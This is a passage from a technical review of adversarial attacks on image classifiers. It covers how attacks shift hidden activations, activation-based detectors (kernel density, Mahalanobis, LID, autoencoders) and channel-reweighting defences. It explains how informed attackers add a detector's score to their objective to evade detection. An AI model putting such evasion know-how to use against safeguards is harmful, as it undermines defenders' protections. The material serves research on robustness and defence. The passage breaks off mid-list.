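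The same caution applies to comparisons between normal and adversarial training. PGD-20 succeeded on every image with the normally trained network but on only about half with the adversarially trained one, so the average change would shrink by nearly half even if successful attacks had the same effect on both networks. This is only approximate, because failed attacks also move z a little. Bai and colleagues write that a network is more robust the closer its two frequency profiles are, but that closeness may partly be an effect of robustness rather than a cause. Separate profiles for successful and failed attacks would help to settle this.

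### What the averages hide

Yan and colleagues divided the average activations by their largest value before plotting them, which removes information about scale. Suppose natural images of a class have average activations of (2.0, 0.4, 0.4) and attacked ones have (1.0, 0.4, 0.4), so the attack has only halved the first channel. Dividing each profile by its own maximum gives (1.0, 0.2, 0.2) and (1.0, 0.4, 0.4), as if the attack had left the first channel alone and doubled the other two. Yan and colleagues don't state whether they divided both profiles by the same number, so some of the apparent over-activation could be a drop in the strongest channel.

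The frequency counts can have the same problem, because the threshold is also relative, at 1% of the image's strongest channel. If the strongest channel is at 4.0, the threshold is 0.04, and a channel at 0.03 counts as inactive. If an attack lowers the strongest channel to 2.0, the threshold falls to 0.02, and the weak channel counts as active even though its value hasn't changed. This probably isn't the main explanation in normally trained networks, because Bai and colleagues found higher magnitudes under attack. It is more plausible in adversarially trained networks, where the magnitude gap has mostly closed and the disputed activity is in weak channels.

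A class average can also hide individual images whose activations are very different from it. *NeuralDivergence* (Park, Hohman and Chau, 2019) presents a visualisation tool that shows the whole distribution of each unit's activations for a class instead of only the mean. The paper demonstrates the tool on a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, using a cat image that the network labels "dog" after a single pixel is altered. In the last two layers, the altered image's activations were very different from those of most dogs, while the original image's were close to those of most cats.

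This is one image, chosen to illustrate the software, and changing one pixel is a very different attack from changing every pixel slightly. Still, the result contrasts with cluster leaping, which makes it risky to generalise from PGD. Bai and colleagues based their profiles on PGD alone, as did Yan and colleagues. An attack that copies the activations of a natural image, as Sabour and colleagues' does, would produce an ordinary profile for the class it imitates.

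### Suppressing one class and promoting another

In *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) described two effects of attacks, suppressing the evidence for the true class and promoting the evidence for the wrong one. They measured both by removing part of a perturbation and recomputing the logits.

They divided each attacked ImageNet image x′ into small squares of 13 by 13 pixels. Let δ_G be the part of the perturbation inside square G, y the true class and t the attacker's target. Removing δ_G changes the two logits by

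d_y = s_y(x′ − δ_G) − s_y(x′)

d_t = s_t(x′) − s_t(x′ − δ_G)

A large d_y means this part of the perturbation was suppressing the true class, and a large d_t means it was promoting the target. Xu and colleagues replaced negative values with a small positive number and computed r = log₂(d_t / d_y). They call the part promotion-dominated if r is above 1, suppression-dominated if r is below −1, and balanced if r is in between. An r above 1 means the promoting effect is more than twice the suppressing one.

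The suppressing parts tended to lie over the areas that the network relied on to recognise the true class, and the promoting parts over areas that supported the target. In one example, the attack changed an image's label from "flatworm" to "knot". When it was allowed to change only the areas that mattered most for "flatworm", it needed a peak distortion of 1.2 instead of 0.25, so changing the label by suppression alone apparently took a much larger perturbation. But this was a targeted attack, whose objective explicitly rewards a higher score for one chosen class, so promotion may matter less when any wrong label will do.

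Xu and colleagues then looked for the same effects inside a ResNet-152 using network dissection, a method that matches channels to human concepts. It marks the places in an image where a channel is most active (the top 5% of its values across the dataset) and measures how much they overlap with regions people have labelled "lamp", "sky" and so on. The channels whose marked regions changed most under PGD tended to match human concepts better than randomly chosen channels, especially in the deeper layers.

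When an attack made the network classify a table lamp as a studio couch, the lamp channels in the last block responded less and the sofa channels responded more. When another attack made it classify an airliner as a seashore, the airplane channels responded less and the beach channels responded more. A channel for "blue" in an early layer stayed active, presumably because sky and sea are both blue.

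This agrees with Yan and colleagues' finding and supports the view that over-activated channels carry evidence for another class instead of being redundant. But the lamp and airliner are only two examples, and network dissection labels a channel with its best-matching concept even if the match is weak, so a "sofa" channel may also respond to many other things.

### Which changes cause the error?

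A channel can change a lot under attack without contributing to the wrong label. To find the channels that do contribute, Coppola and Lee (2024, *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*) ran a network on a natural image and on its attacked version, replaced a few channels of the natural activations with the attacked ones, and let the remaining layers compute a label. They used only natural images that the network classified correctly, so every error came from the replaced channels.

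They transplanted attacked channels in the first convolutional layer of three normally trained networks. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, this layer has 16 channels. Transplanting a single channel attacked with Auto-PGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD used in AutoAttack, lowered accuracy by up to 19%. Transplanting the most damaging set of three lowered it by 98%, although most of the 560 possible sets had little effect. In an EfficientNetV2 trained on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, some sets of four channels out of 32 lowered accuracy by more than half.

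When Coppola and Lee used Carlini and Wagner's attack or HopSkipJump, a black-box attack, they had to transplant nearly all 16 channels of the ResNet-20 to cause a comparable loss of accuracy. But the sets of channels that changed the logits most under one attack were mostly the same under the other two. The network seems to determine which channels are vulnerable, though attacks differ in how much they exploit a few of them. This gives some support to studies that use only PGD, but the result comes from an early layer and may not hold for z.

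At the penultimate layer, a transplant doesn't even require an experiment. The last layer is linear, so replacing z_i with its attacked value z′_i changes the gap between the true class y and the wrong class k by exactly

(W_yi − W_ki) · (z′_i − z_i)

For the cat image whose activations move to the centre of the dog cluster, the first channel changes the gap by −2.55, the second by 0, and the third by −2.70, so the gap falls from 2.70 to −2.55. Restoring only the third channel would raise the gap to 0.15, just enough for the network to output "cat" again. Restoring only the first would raise it to 0, a tie.

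So we can calculate exactly how much each channel contributes to each error. The plots of average activations don't show this because they leave out the weights for the wrong class and average over images that may have moved towards different classes. Even an exact breakdown would describe only the attack that produced z′, not what an attacker could still do once a defence suppressed the third channel.

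### Vision transformers and CLIP

All these measurements come from convolutional networks. Many current image models are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them together. The measures used by Bai and colleagues and by Yan and colleagues don't apply directly to vision transformers, so it is unclear whether the same pattern holds in those models.

The vector that a vision transformer passes to its last linear layer usually has both positive and negative entries, because no ReLU comes just before that layer. Counting entries above 1% of the maximum would therefore treat a large negative entry as inactive. Activity in a negatively relevant channel can only lower the logit in a ResNet-18, but it can raise the logit in a vision transformer. For example, if an entry has a weight of −0.5 and its value falls from −1 to −3, its contribution to the logit rises from 0.5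 to 1.5.

Scale also behaves differently in a standard vision transformer, which applies layer normalisation before the last layer. This shifts and rescales the entries of each vector so that they have a mean of zero and a fixed spread. The network then applies a learned adjustment to each entry, so the vector's length can still vary, but an attack can't just make all the activations larger. The higher magnitudes that Bai and colleagues found in normally trained networks may therefore have no close equivalent in these transformers.

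Individual channels are even harder to interpret in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. To classify an image, CLIP computes one vector for the image and one for a short text naming each class, scales them all to length one, and picks the class whose text vector has the largest dot product with the image vector. Rotating all the vectors in the same way changes their individual entries, so an uneven profile can become even, but every dot product stays the same and so does every label. "More uniform activation" therefore doesn't describe anything that affects CLIP's output.

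Comparing architectures would require a measure that doesn't depend on ReLU or on the choice of axes. One candidate is how far an attack moves the activation vector along the direction that separates the true class from the wrong one, relative to how much the activations of natural images vary along that direction. For CLIP, that direction is the difference between the text vectors for the two classes.

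## Can the change be used to detect an attack?

A detector based on the change in z can detect ordinary attacks, sometimes very reliably. But attackers who know about the detector have usually found a way to evade it.

A detector scores how suspicious each image looks, and the user rejects images that score above some threshold. The true positive rate is the share of attacked images that are rejected, and the false positive rate is the share of natural images that are rejected. Most papers summarise the two rates with the AUC, the probability that a random attacked image gets a more suspicious score than a random natural one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

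A high AUC doesn't guarantee a usable detector. Suppose 10% of natural images score higher than every attacked image, and the other 90% score lower than every attacked image. The AUC is 90%, but to catch even one attacked image, the user must reject at least 10% of the natural ones.

### Distance from natural activations

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assumed that an attacked image leaves the region its true class occupies in the last hidden layer and moves towards the wrong class's region without quite reaching it. Their detector stores z for the training images of each class. When the network gives a new image x the label t, the detector compares z(x) with the stored activations of class t:

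K(x) = Σ_{i in class t} exp( −‖z(x) − z(x_i)‖² / σ² )

A low K makes the image suspicious. The constant σ sets how close a training image must be to add much to the sum. One at distance σ adds 0.37, while one at 3σ adds about 0.0001.

This score can fail when an attacked image's activations are very near those of the wrong class, so Feinman and colleagues added a second score based on dropout, a training technique that switches off random units. They left dropout on at test time, ran each image through the network 50 times and measured how much the outputs varied. A logistic regression then combined the two scores.

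They tested the detector on MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The attacks included FGSM, the basic iterative method (BIM, an early relative of PGD) and a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack (CW). The AUC over all attacks was 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN. Some of the natural images had random noise as large as the attacks' perturbations, so the detector was not just reacting to any disturbance.

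The two scores can give very different results. When BIM continued well past the decision boundary on CIFAR-10, K fell for 98.8% of images, but the dropout variance rose for only 4.0%. The network's predictions were usually more stable under dropout after the attack than before it. This fits the earlier finding that iterative attacks often go far beyond the boundary.

K treats a given distance in z the same way in every direction. Natural activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used a score that takes this into account. They computed the mean activation μ_c of each class and a single covariance matrix Σ, which describes how natural activations spread around their class means. Their score is

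M(x) = max_c [ −(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) ]

The expression after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance. M is close to zero for an image near some class mean and very negative for an image far from all of them.

For example, a network's z might have two channels, with natural cats averaging (2, 3) and natural dogs averaging (8, 3). Within each class, the first channel has a variance of 1, the second has a variance of 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated. The squared Mahalanobis distance from a class mean is the squared difference in the first channel plus four times the squared difference in the second. If the activations are Gaussian, 1% of natural dogs have a squared distance above 9.21 from the dog mean, so the defender sets the threshold there.

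| Attacked cat image | z | Squared distance from cat mean | Squared distance from dog mean | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (7, 5) | 41 | 17 | Labelled "dog", caught |
| B | (7, 3.5) | 26 | 2 | Labelled "dog", passes |

A and the point (10.2, 3) are both only about 2.2 from the dog mean in Euclidean distance. But (10.2, 3) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of just 4.8, because activations for natural dog images vary more in the first channel than in the second.

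The second channel has the same mean for both classes, so it has no effect on the label if the network picks the class with the nearer mean. If the budget allows, an attacker who has reached A can therefore lower the second channel until z reaches B, where the detector no longer flags the input.

Lee and colleagues' full detector averages each channel over its grid at the end of every block of the network and computes M from those averages. Before scoring, it changes the image by one small step in the direction that raises M, which made natural and abnormal images easier to separate in their experiments. A logistic regression then weights the scores from the layers.

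### Directions that natural images barely use

Why the Mahalanobis score works is clearer after a change of axes. Principal component analysis (PCA) rotates the axes so that the first one follows the direction in which natural activations vary most, the second follows the direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. If a_j is an image's difference from the mean along component j, and λ_j is the variance of natural activations along it, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

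Σ_j a_j² / λ_j

A difference of 1 adds 0.1 to this sum along a component with a variance of 10, but adds 100 along a component with a variance of 0.01. The score is therefore very sensitive to small movements in directions where the activations of natural images vary little.

This sensitivity may matter more than the distance to any class. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) tested a version of the score that ignores the classes, and this version detected FGSM, BIM, CW and DeepFool (an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary) about as well as Lee and colleagues' version.

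Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, had already found that attacks affect activations in these directions. They applied PCA to the first fully connected layer of a VGG-16, using 50,000 natural ImageNet images and 4,000 attacked ones. On the first two components, the attacked images were mixed in with the natural ones, mostly near the centre. On the last 1,000 to 1,500 components, the attacked images varied more than the natural ones, and some were 5 or 10 standard deviations from the mean.

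A classifier that used the last components separated the two groups with more than 99% accuracy, but Li and Li decided against it. Those components contribute almost nothing to the class scores, so an attacker who knew about the detector could remove the traces and keep the wrong label. Removing the traces this way is the move from A to B in the two-channel example. The same objection probably applies to the Mahalanobis score, to the extent that it relies on such components.

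They built their detector on the convolutional layers instead. At such a layer, every position in the grid has one value per channel, so a single image supplies a whole sample of activation vectors. The detector works in three steps:

1. It converts the vectors to principal components, divides each component by its standard deviation among natural images, and averages the absolute values over the grid.
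2. It adds each channel's minimum, maximum and quartiles.
3. It passes these statistics to a chain of linear classifiers, one per layer. Each can accept the image as natural or send it on to the next, and an image that none of them accepts counts as attacked.

The attack was L-BFGS, an early method that optimises the perturbation directly. The detector was 83.4% accurate on AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, and 90.7% accurate on VGG-16.

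Li and Li argued that gradient attacks couldn't target the detector because its statistics aren't differentiable everywhere. This is weak protection, because an attacker can still follow the gradient of a minimum, for instance, which is the gradient of whichever entry is currently smallest.

### The spacing of the neighbours

Two images can have equally dense surroundings but differ in how their neighbours are arranged. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) based a detector on this difference in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*. Doubling the radius around a data point takes in four times as many neighbours (2²) if the points fill a flat sheet, and eight times as many (2³) if they fill a solid block. The exponent, 2 or 3 here, is the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID).

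Ma and colleagues argue that natural data lie close to surfaces of fairly low dimension. A perturbation can change every pixel independently, so it tends to push an image off its surface, and the LID should rise. They estimate it from the distances r₁ to r_k between an image's activations and those of its k nearest natural neighbours:

LID(x) = −[ (1/k) Σ_i ln(r_i / r_k) ]⁻¹

The estimate is about 1.7 for four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, and about 8.5 for four at 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4. A high value means the neighbours are all at nearly the same distance from the point, as they would be if the point were some way off the surface that contains them.

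The detector computes one LID estimate per layer, usually from the input's 20 nearest neighbors among 100 natural images, and a logistic regression combines the estimates. On a 12-layer CIFAR-10 network, it detected CW attacks with an AUC of 98.9%, compared with 91.4% for kernel density alone. FGSM attacks were harder to detect, with AUCs of 82.4% for LID and 64.9% for kernel density.

These figures don't carry over well to other set-ups. When Lee and colleagues tested LID on a ResNet-34 with the same dataset, its AUC was only 82.2% for CW but rose to 99.7% for FGSM. The networks and probably the attack settings differed, so comparing detectors across papers is unreliable.

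### Which layers separate best?

In *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020), Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on natural activations from the end of each block in two kinds of convolutional network, ResNet and DenseNet. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a vector with fewer entries and tries to rebuild the original from it. Each trained autoencoder gives two numbers, the reconstruction error and the length of the compressed vector. The error should be large for activations unlike those the autoencoder was trained on.

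Early layers already separated FGSM images from natural ones. With DeepFool, CW and PGD, the activations stayed among the natural ones for several blocks, and the last layers separated them best. Strengthening the perturbation raised the reconstruction error more than it changed the length of the compressed vector. Wójcik and colleagues take this as evidence that attacks mainly move activations away from the natural data rather than within it.

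Other results agree only in part. Ma and colleagues found that LID hardly distinguished CW images in the convolutional layers of their CIFAR-10 network, began to distinguish them in the fully connected layers, and worked best at the softmax output. But Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis score often separated DeepFool images better in the lower blocks of a DenseNet than at the end. The best layer evidently depends on the score as well as the attack.

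Security is another reason to monitor several layers. An attacker can copy penultimate activations more easily than early ones, so a detector that uses only z is probably the easiest to evade.

The next table gives AUCs on CIFAR-10 for detectors on a ResNet-34. Lee and colleagues measured all the rows except the two for autoencoders, which Wójcik and colleagues measured using the same procedure.

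| Detector | Attacks used to train it | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density plus the network's confidence | The one tested | 81.2% | 82.3% | 81.1% | 55.9% |
| LID | The one tested | 99.7% | 96.3% | 88.5% | 82.2% |
| Mahalanobis | The one tested | 99.9% | 99.6% | 91.6% | 95.8% |
| Autoencoders | The one tested | 100.0% | 99.6% | 86.4% | 95.0% |
| Kernel density plus the network's confidence | FGSM only | 83.5% | 16.2% | 76.8% | 56.3% |
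| LID | FGSM only | 99.7% | 95.4% | 71.9% | 77.5% |
| Mahalanobis | FGSM only | 99.9% | 98.9% | 78.1% | 93.9% |
| Autoencoders | None | 97.2% | 94.9% | 78.2% | 74.3% |

The first four rows give the most favorable results because the detectors were trained on the same attack they were tested on, which a real defender usually can't do. Without that advantage, the autoencoders' AUC for CW falls from 95.0% to 74.3%. The kernel-density detector trained on FGSM does much worse than guessing when tested on BIM. It usually ranks attacked images as less suspicious than natural ones, which shows that a pattern learned from one attack can mislead a detector on another.

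None of the attacks in this table took the detector into account.

### Adding the detector's score to the attack

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers, including Feinman and colleagues' two scores and Li and Li's cascade. They considered attackers with no, partial or full knowledge of the detector.

The fully informed attacker adds a penalty for being detected to the usual objective. For kernel density, this becomes

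minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · [ ℓ(x′) + max(−log K(x′) − τ, 0) ]

ℓ is the usual term for changing the label, and c sets its weight relative to the size of the perturbation. Carlini and Wagner set τ to the median of −log K among the training images, so the last term reaches zero once the attacked image scores as more natural than half of them. They first ran the ordinary attack, then used gradient descent from its result to lower the detector's score.

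On MNIST this evaded the kernel-density detector, but the average perturbation rose from 2.05 to 3.81 in Euclidean distance, which is large enough for people to begin to notice. The attack worked just as well when it estimated K from a separate 5% of the training images, so the attacker didn't need the defender's data.

On CIFAR-10, no special attack was necessary, because the nearest adversarial example had a higher K than the original image in 80% of cases. Feinman and colleagues had found a lower K in 92.4% of cases for their CW attack. Their version of the attack tries to change few pixels, and its perturbations had an average Euclidean size of 2.70, while Carlini and Wagner's attack needed only about 0.17 on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. A large perturbation may well change z in a detectable way that the smallest one able to fool the network doesn't. The two papers also used different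 networks, so perturbation size may not fully explain the difference.

Li and Li's detector also did badly against an attacker unaware of it. Carlini and Wagner retrained it on CW images, and on CIFAR-10 its first stage caught 56% of attacked images while flagging 40% of natural ones. They report a false positive rate of 98% for the whole cascade, but this figure may be unfair because they describe a cascade that rejects an image if any stage rejects it. Li and Li's cascade accepts an image if any stage accepts it, which keeps the false positive rate down.

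Four of the other results show what an informed attacker gains and what it costs.

| Detector and dataset | CW attack by an unaware attacker | Average perturbation, undefended network → attack that evades the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Extra output class for attacked images, MNIST | 98.5% detected | 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Second network that reads hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 81% detected, with 28% false positives | 0.169 → 0.227 |
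| Dropout variance, MNIST | 75% detected | 2.05 → 3.68 |
| Dropout variance, CIFAR-10 | 95% detected | about 0.2 → 1.1 |

The second network caught 99% of images attacked with simpler methods such as FGSM, so its performance depended heavily on the attack, even when the attacker didn't know about the network.

The detector based on dropout variance was the hardest to fool. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack on it treated detection as an extra class, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. They traced the failure to their objective, which varied too much in scale for gradient descent to work well. They then sampled several versions of the network, each with different units switched off, and looked for a perturbation that made all of them give the wrong label. This fooled the detector 98% of the time, which showed that the first attack had greatly overstated its robustness.

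A difference between attacked and natural images may also be specific to one dataset. One of the ten detectors applied PCA to the pixels themselves and worked on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner found that it was responding to the borders of the images, which are almost always black in natural MNIST digits but slightly grey after an attack. They could not detect a difference on CIFAR-10, which has no such borders.

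Their results show that some detectors can still hinder an attacker. They measured how much larger a perturbation had to be to evade each detector, without setting a fixed limit on its size. An attacker limited to a perturbation of 2.5 on MNIST would often have failed against kernel density or dropout variance. But the increase was much smaller for most other detectors, and on CIFAR-10 all the perturbations remained imperceptible, even those that defeated dropout variance.

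Ma and colleagues published LID the following year and tested it against an informed attack themselves. They added the LID of the layer just before the softmax to the CW objective. When the detector used only that layer, the attack failed on 100% of MNIST images, 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of SVHN images. The attack failed on every image when the detector used all layers.

These numbers are weak evidence of robustness. The attack on the all-layer detector included the LID of only one layer, so it didn't target most of what the detector measured. The failures against the single-layer detector are also suspicious. The objective penalised large perturbations but set no hard limit on them, and the weight on fooling the network and the detector could go as high as a million. At that weight, turning the image into a natural photograph of another class would be a good solution, and the detector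 would normally accept it. An attack that can't find even this solution probably has an optimisation problem, as Carlini and Wagner's first attack on dropout variance did. The LID formula may cause such problems, because an image's nearest neighbours change as the attack modifies it.

Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found that LID was ineffective at detecting attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when the attacker computed the perturbation on a different network. This attacker needs no knowledge of the detector or the protected network. They also varied how confident the attack made the network in the wrong class, and concluded from both experiments that LID has a limited ability to characterise adversarial examples.

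The Mahalanobis score should be easier to target than LID. Lee and colleagues' detector computes the score's gradient with respect to the pixels to adjust an image before scoring it. An attacker could use the same gradient to raise the score while changing the label.

### If detection worked, classification would too

A better detector may still be possible despite these failures, but Tramèr (2021) gives a more general reason for doubt. He proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that anyone with a robust detector for perturbations of size ε could build a robust classifier for perturbations of size ε/2.

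A system that either labels or rejects each image is robust at ε for a natural image x if it labels x correctly and gives every image within ε of x either that same label or a rejection. A new classifier can be built from this system. Given an input x̂, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system doesn't reject, and outputs the label the system gives that image.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. The search always finds an image, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂, and so within ε of x. The system either labels such an image correctly or rejects it, and the search skips rejected images, so the new classifier outputs the correct label.

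The difficulty is the number of images to search. For a CIFAR-10 image and ε/2 = 4/255, each of the 3,072 colour values has up to nine options, which gives up to about 10^2,931 images to check. Gradient descent might find an acceptable image sooner, but this isn't guaranteed. The proof therefore doesn't provide a practical classifier, and robust detection could still be feasible even if robust classification takes too much computation.

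In the other direction, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be used to build a detector that is robust at ε. The detector accepts an image only if the classifier gives the same label to every image within ε/2 of it. If an attacker moves x by up to ε, the midpoint between x and the attacked image is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels that midpoint correctly, so the detector either accepts the attacked image with the correct label or rejects it. Ignoring computation, replacing classification with detection therefore at most doubles the perturbation size a defence can handle.

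The construction also needs no extra training data. If a detector trained on the CIFAR-10 training set were robust at 16/255 for 90% of test images, the same training images would be enough to build a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255. The adversarially trained networks described earlier have robust accuracy below 50% at 8/255.

Tramèr uses this as a sanity check on published results. He examined 14 detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than the state of the art. Such a claim could still be true, but it would mean a breakthrough in robust classification. Given how the ten earlier detectors fared, it is more likely that the evaluation missed a stronger attack. The check applies to any detector, whichever layers it uses, but only to claims about every perturbation within the budget. A detector reported to catch 95% of ordinary PGD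 images may really catch that many, and it can still be useful against attackers who don't know it is there.

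## How can reweighting channels counter the change?

A network can turn down the channels that an attack activates by multiplying each channel by a number before using it. Bai et al. and Yan et al. both built defences on this idea after finding that attacked images activate channels that natural images of the same class rarely activate. Both defences need an image's class to choose the multipliers, but the network often misclassifies the image under attack.

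### Channel-wise activation suppressing

Bai and colleagues' method, channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS), adds a small module to a hidden layer, normally after the last convolutional block. The module works in three steps:

1. It averages each channel over its grid. After the last block, this gives z.
2. A linear auxiliary classifier, with a weight M_ci for every class c and channel i, turns the averages into class scores.
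3. The module picks a class c, multiplies every value in channel i by M_ci, and passes the result to the next layer.

During training, c is the true class. At test time the true class is unknown, so the module uses the class with the highest auxiliary score.

The auxiliary weights and the rest of the network learn together, by minimising a joint loss:

L = CE(p(x′), y) + (β/S) · Σ_s CE(p̂_s(x′), y)

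CE is the cross-entropy, p contains the network's final probabilities, and p̂_s contains those of the auxiliary classifier in module s. S is the number of modules, and β sets how much the auxiliary predictions count. Adversarial training uses this joint loss both to generate the perturbations and to update all the parameters. The auxiliary classifiers add little overhead. The one after the last block of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 needs only 512 × 10 = 5,120 weights.

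The module can do more than suppress channels, because its weights are not restricted to values between 0 and 1. A weight near zero suppresses a channel, a weight of 3 amplifies it, and a negative weight gives the last layer negative activations, which it would never receive in an ordinary ResNet-18.

### An attacked cat under CAS

In the three-channel example, suppose an attack raises the cat image's third channel from 0.2 to 2.2 and leaves the others unchanged, so z = (2.0, 1.0, 2.2). "Dog" now scores 1.7 and "cat" scores 1.4. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the auxiliary classifier has the same weights as the last layer, (1.0, 0.5, −0.5) for "cat" and (−0.5, 0.5, 1.0) for "dog".

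| Mask | z after the mask | "Cat" logit | "Dog" logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2.0, 1.0, 2.2) | 1.40 | 1.70 |
| CAS with the weights for "cat" | (2.0, 0.5, −1.1) | 2.80 | −1.85 |
| CAS with the weights for "dog" | (−1.0, 0.5, 2.2) | −1.85 | 2.95 |

The mask for "cat" would undo the attack, but the module applies the mask for "dog" because the auxiliary classifier also outputs "dog". It receives the same attacked activations as the last layer and has the same weights. The mask increases the lead of whichever class the auxiliary classifier predicts, so the lead of "dog" grows from 0.3 to 4.8.

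This happens because of the squares in the chosen class's new logit, which is

Σ_i W_ci² · z_i

Neither W_ci² nor z_i can be negative, so no channel can now lower the logit for class c, including those that did before. This can change the prediction even for an unperturbed image. For example, an unperturbed image of a dog with z = (0.3, 1.0, 2.0) has logits of 2.35 for "dog" and −0.20 for "cat", but the mask for "cat" changes them to −0.90 and 1.05.

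If the last layer repeats the auxiliary classifier's prediction, the network is only as robust as that classifier. Training with the true class's mask doesn't correct this, because the mask already reveals the class, so the last layer can reach a low loss without learning much from the image.

In a real network, the auxiliary classifier and the last layer have separate weights, which can differ. However, Bai and colleagues observe that a module close to the output can learn to make predictions very similar to the final layer's.

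CAS could still improve robustness by changing what the earlier layers learn. Training multiplies each image's activations by the mask for its true class, which may lead the network to concentrate the evidence for each class in a few channels. Bai and colleagues found that, in the trained network, both natural and attacked images activated the rarely used channels much less often, and the activations of each class clustered more tightly. They therefore describe CAS as a training strategy, and on that view the multiplication at test time may matter less than the training.

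### How much CAS improved robustness

Bai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with and without CAS, and attacked the last checkpoint. Their attacks on the CAS networks raised the joint loss, so these attacks also targeted the auxiliary classifier. The last column of the table gives the lower of the two attack results for each network.

| Training method | Clean accuracy, without → with CAS | PGD-20 | CW | Lower of PGD-20 and CW |
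|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.27% → 86.79% | 46.50% → 48.88% | 48.97% → 53.33% | 46.50% → 48.88% |
| TRADES | 83.50% → 85.83% | 52.80% → 55.99% | 50.90% → 67.17% | 50.90% → 55.99% |
| MART | 82.16% → 86.95% | 52.67% → 54.37% | 49.44% → 63.16% | 49.44% → 54.37% |

The gains against CW are large, but most of the gain for TRADES and MART can't be real robustness. PGD-20 lowers the accuracy of the TRADES network with CAS to 55.99%, so at least 44% of the test images have a perturbation that causes a wrong label. CW fails to find one for at least 11% of the test images where PGD-20 succeeds. The last column is therefore more reliable, and it shows gains of 2.4 to 5.1 percentage points.

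Bai and colleagues attribute the large gains against the CW attack to wider margins between the classes. The mask in the example widens the gap between the logits, but this doesn't protect the image, because the label still changes where the auxiliary classifier's prediction changes.

The wider gap can also steer an attack in the wrong direction. As long as the auxiliary prediction for the cat image is "cat", the gap in favour of "cat" after the mask is 1.5 · z₁ + 0.75 · z₃, so it grows from 3.15 to 4.5 as the attack raises the third channel, z₃, from 0.2 to 2.0. At 2.0 the auxiliary scores are tied, and the slightest further increase turns a lead of 4.5 for "cat" into a lead of 4.5 for "dog". An attack that followed only the final margin would therefore lower z₃, moving the image away from the boundary. Adding the auxiliary loss to the attack provides a gradient in the right direction, but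 how much this helps depends on the weight given to that loss.

One of the black-box tests is consistent with this explanation. NAttack searches for a perturbation using the network's outputs and a margin objective like CW's. In a test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with up to 20,000 queries, CAS raised accuracy under NAttack from 45.05% to 83.32%. Since PGD-20 fools the same kind of network on more than half of the images, NAttack probably missed many perturbations that would have worked.

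Bai and colleagues also tested whether the auxiliary classifier alone explains the improvement. They trained a network with the auxiliary loss but left out the multiplication, both in training and at test time. Its accuracy was 44.20% under PGD-20 and 46.27% under CW, lower than with plain adversarial training. So the mask is necessary for the gain. We can't tell from this test whether the mask makes the activations more robust or only makes successful perturbations harder to find, because leaving it out removes both effects.

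The module's position matters a lot:

| Where the CAS module is | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| No module | 84.27% | 46.50% | 48.97% |
| After block 2 | 71.89% | 40.26% | 46.46% |
| After block 3 | 83.05% | 47.84% | 48.19% |
| After block 4 (the last) | 86.79% | 48.88% | 53.33% |
| After blocks 3 and 4 | 83.77% | 48.27% | 54.62% |

Bai and colleagues suggest that shallow activations are less closely related to the classes, so a module placed there misidentifies the important channels. This explains why block 2 does so badly. It also means that CAS can't easily act on the early layers, where several experiments have located much of the vulnerability.

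The gain under PGD-20 varied with the dataset and the network. With plain adversarial training, it was 9.4 points for a ResNet-18 on SVHN, 3.7 points for a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, and only 0.7 points for a VGG16 on CIFAR-10. CAS also raised the clean accuracy of a normally trained network from 92.75% to 94.56%, so some of its benefit is unrelated to attacks.

### Using more than one class

Yan and colleagues object that Bai and colleagues never showed that CAS suppresses the intended channels. Their own method, channel-wise importance-based feature selection (CIFS), computes each channel's relevance and converts it into a non-negative multiplier.

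At each masked layer, CIFS begins with a prediction from an auxiliary classifier. It adds up the k largest class scores and computes how this sum would change if every value in channel i rose by the same small amount δ_i:

g_i = ∂/∂δ_i Σ_{c in top k} p_c, at δ = 0

Here p_c is the auxiliary score for class c, before any softmax. If the auxiliary classifier is a linear layer applied to the channel averages, g_i is the sum of channel i's weights for the top k classes. During training, the true class replaces the top prediction, and the other top predictions stay the same.

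These gradients could come from the network's later layers, but training would then have to differentiate a gradient, which requires second-order derivatives, or third-order ones with masks at two layers. Yan and colleagues expected this to make training unstable, so they took the gradients from the auxiliary classifier instead.

They tried three functions for turning relevances into multipliers:

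- sigmoid: m_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−α g_i)), with α = 10
- softplus: m_i = (1/α) · log(1 + exp(α g_i)), with α = 5
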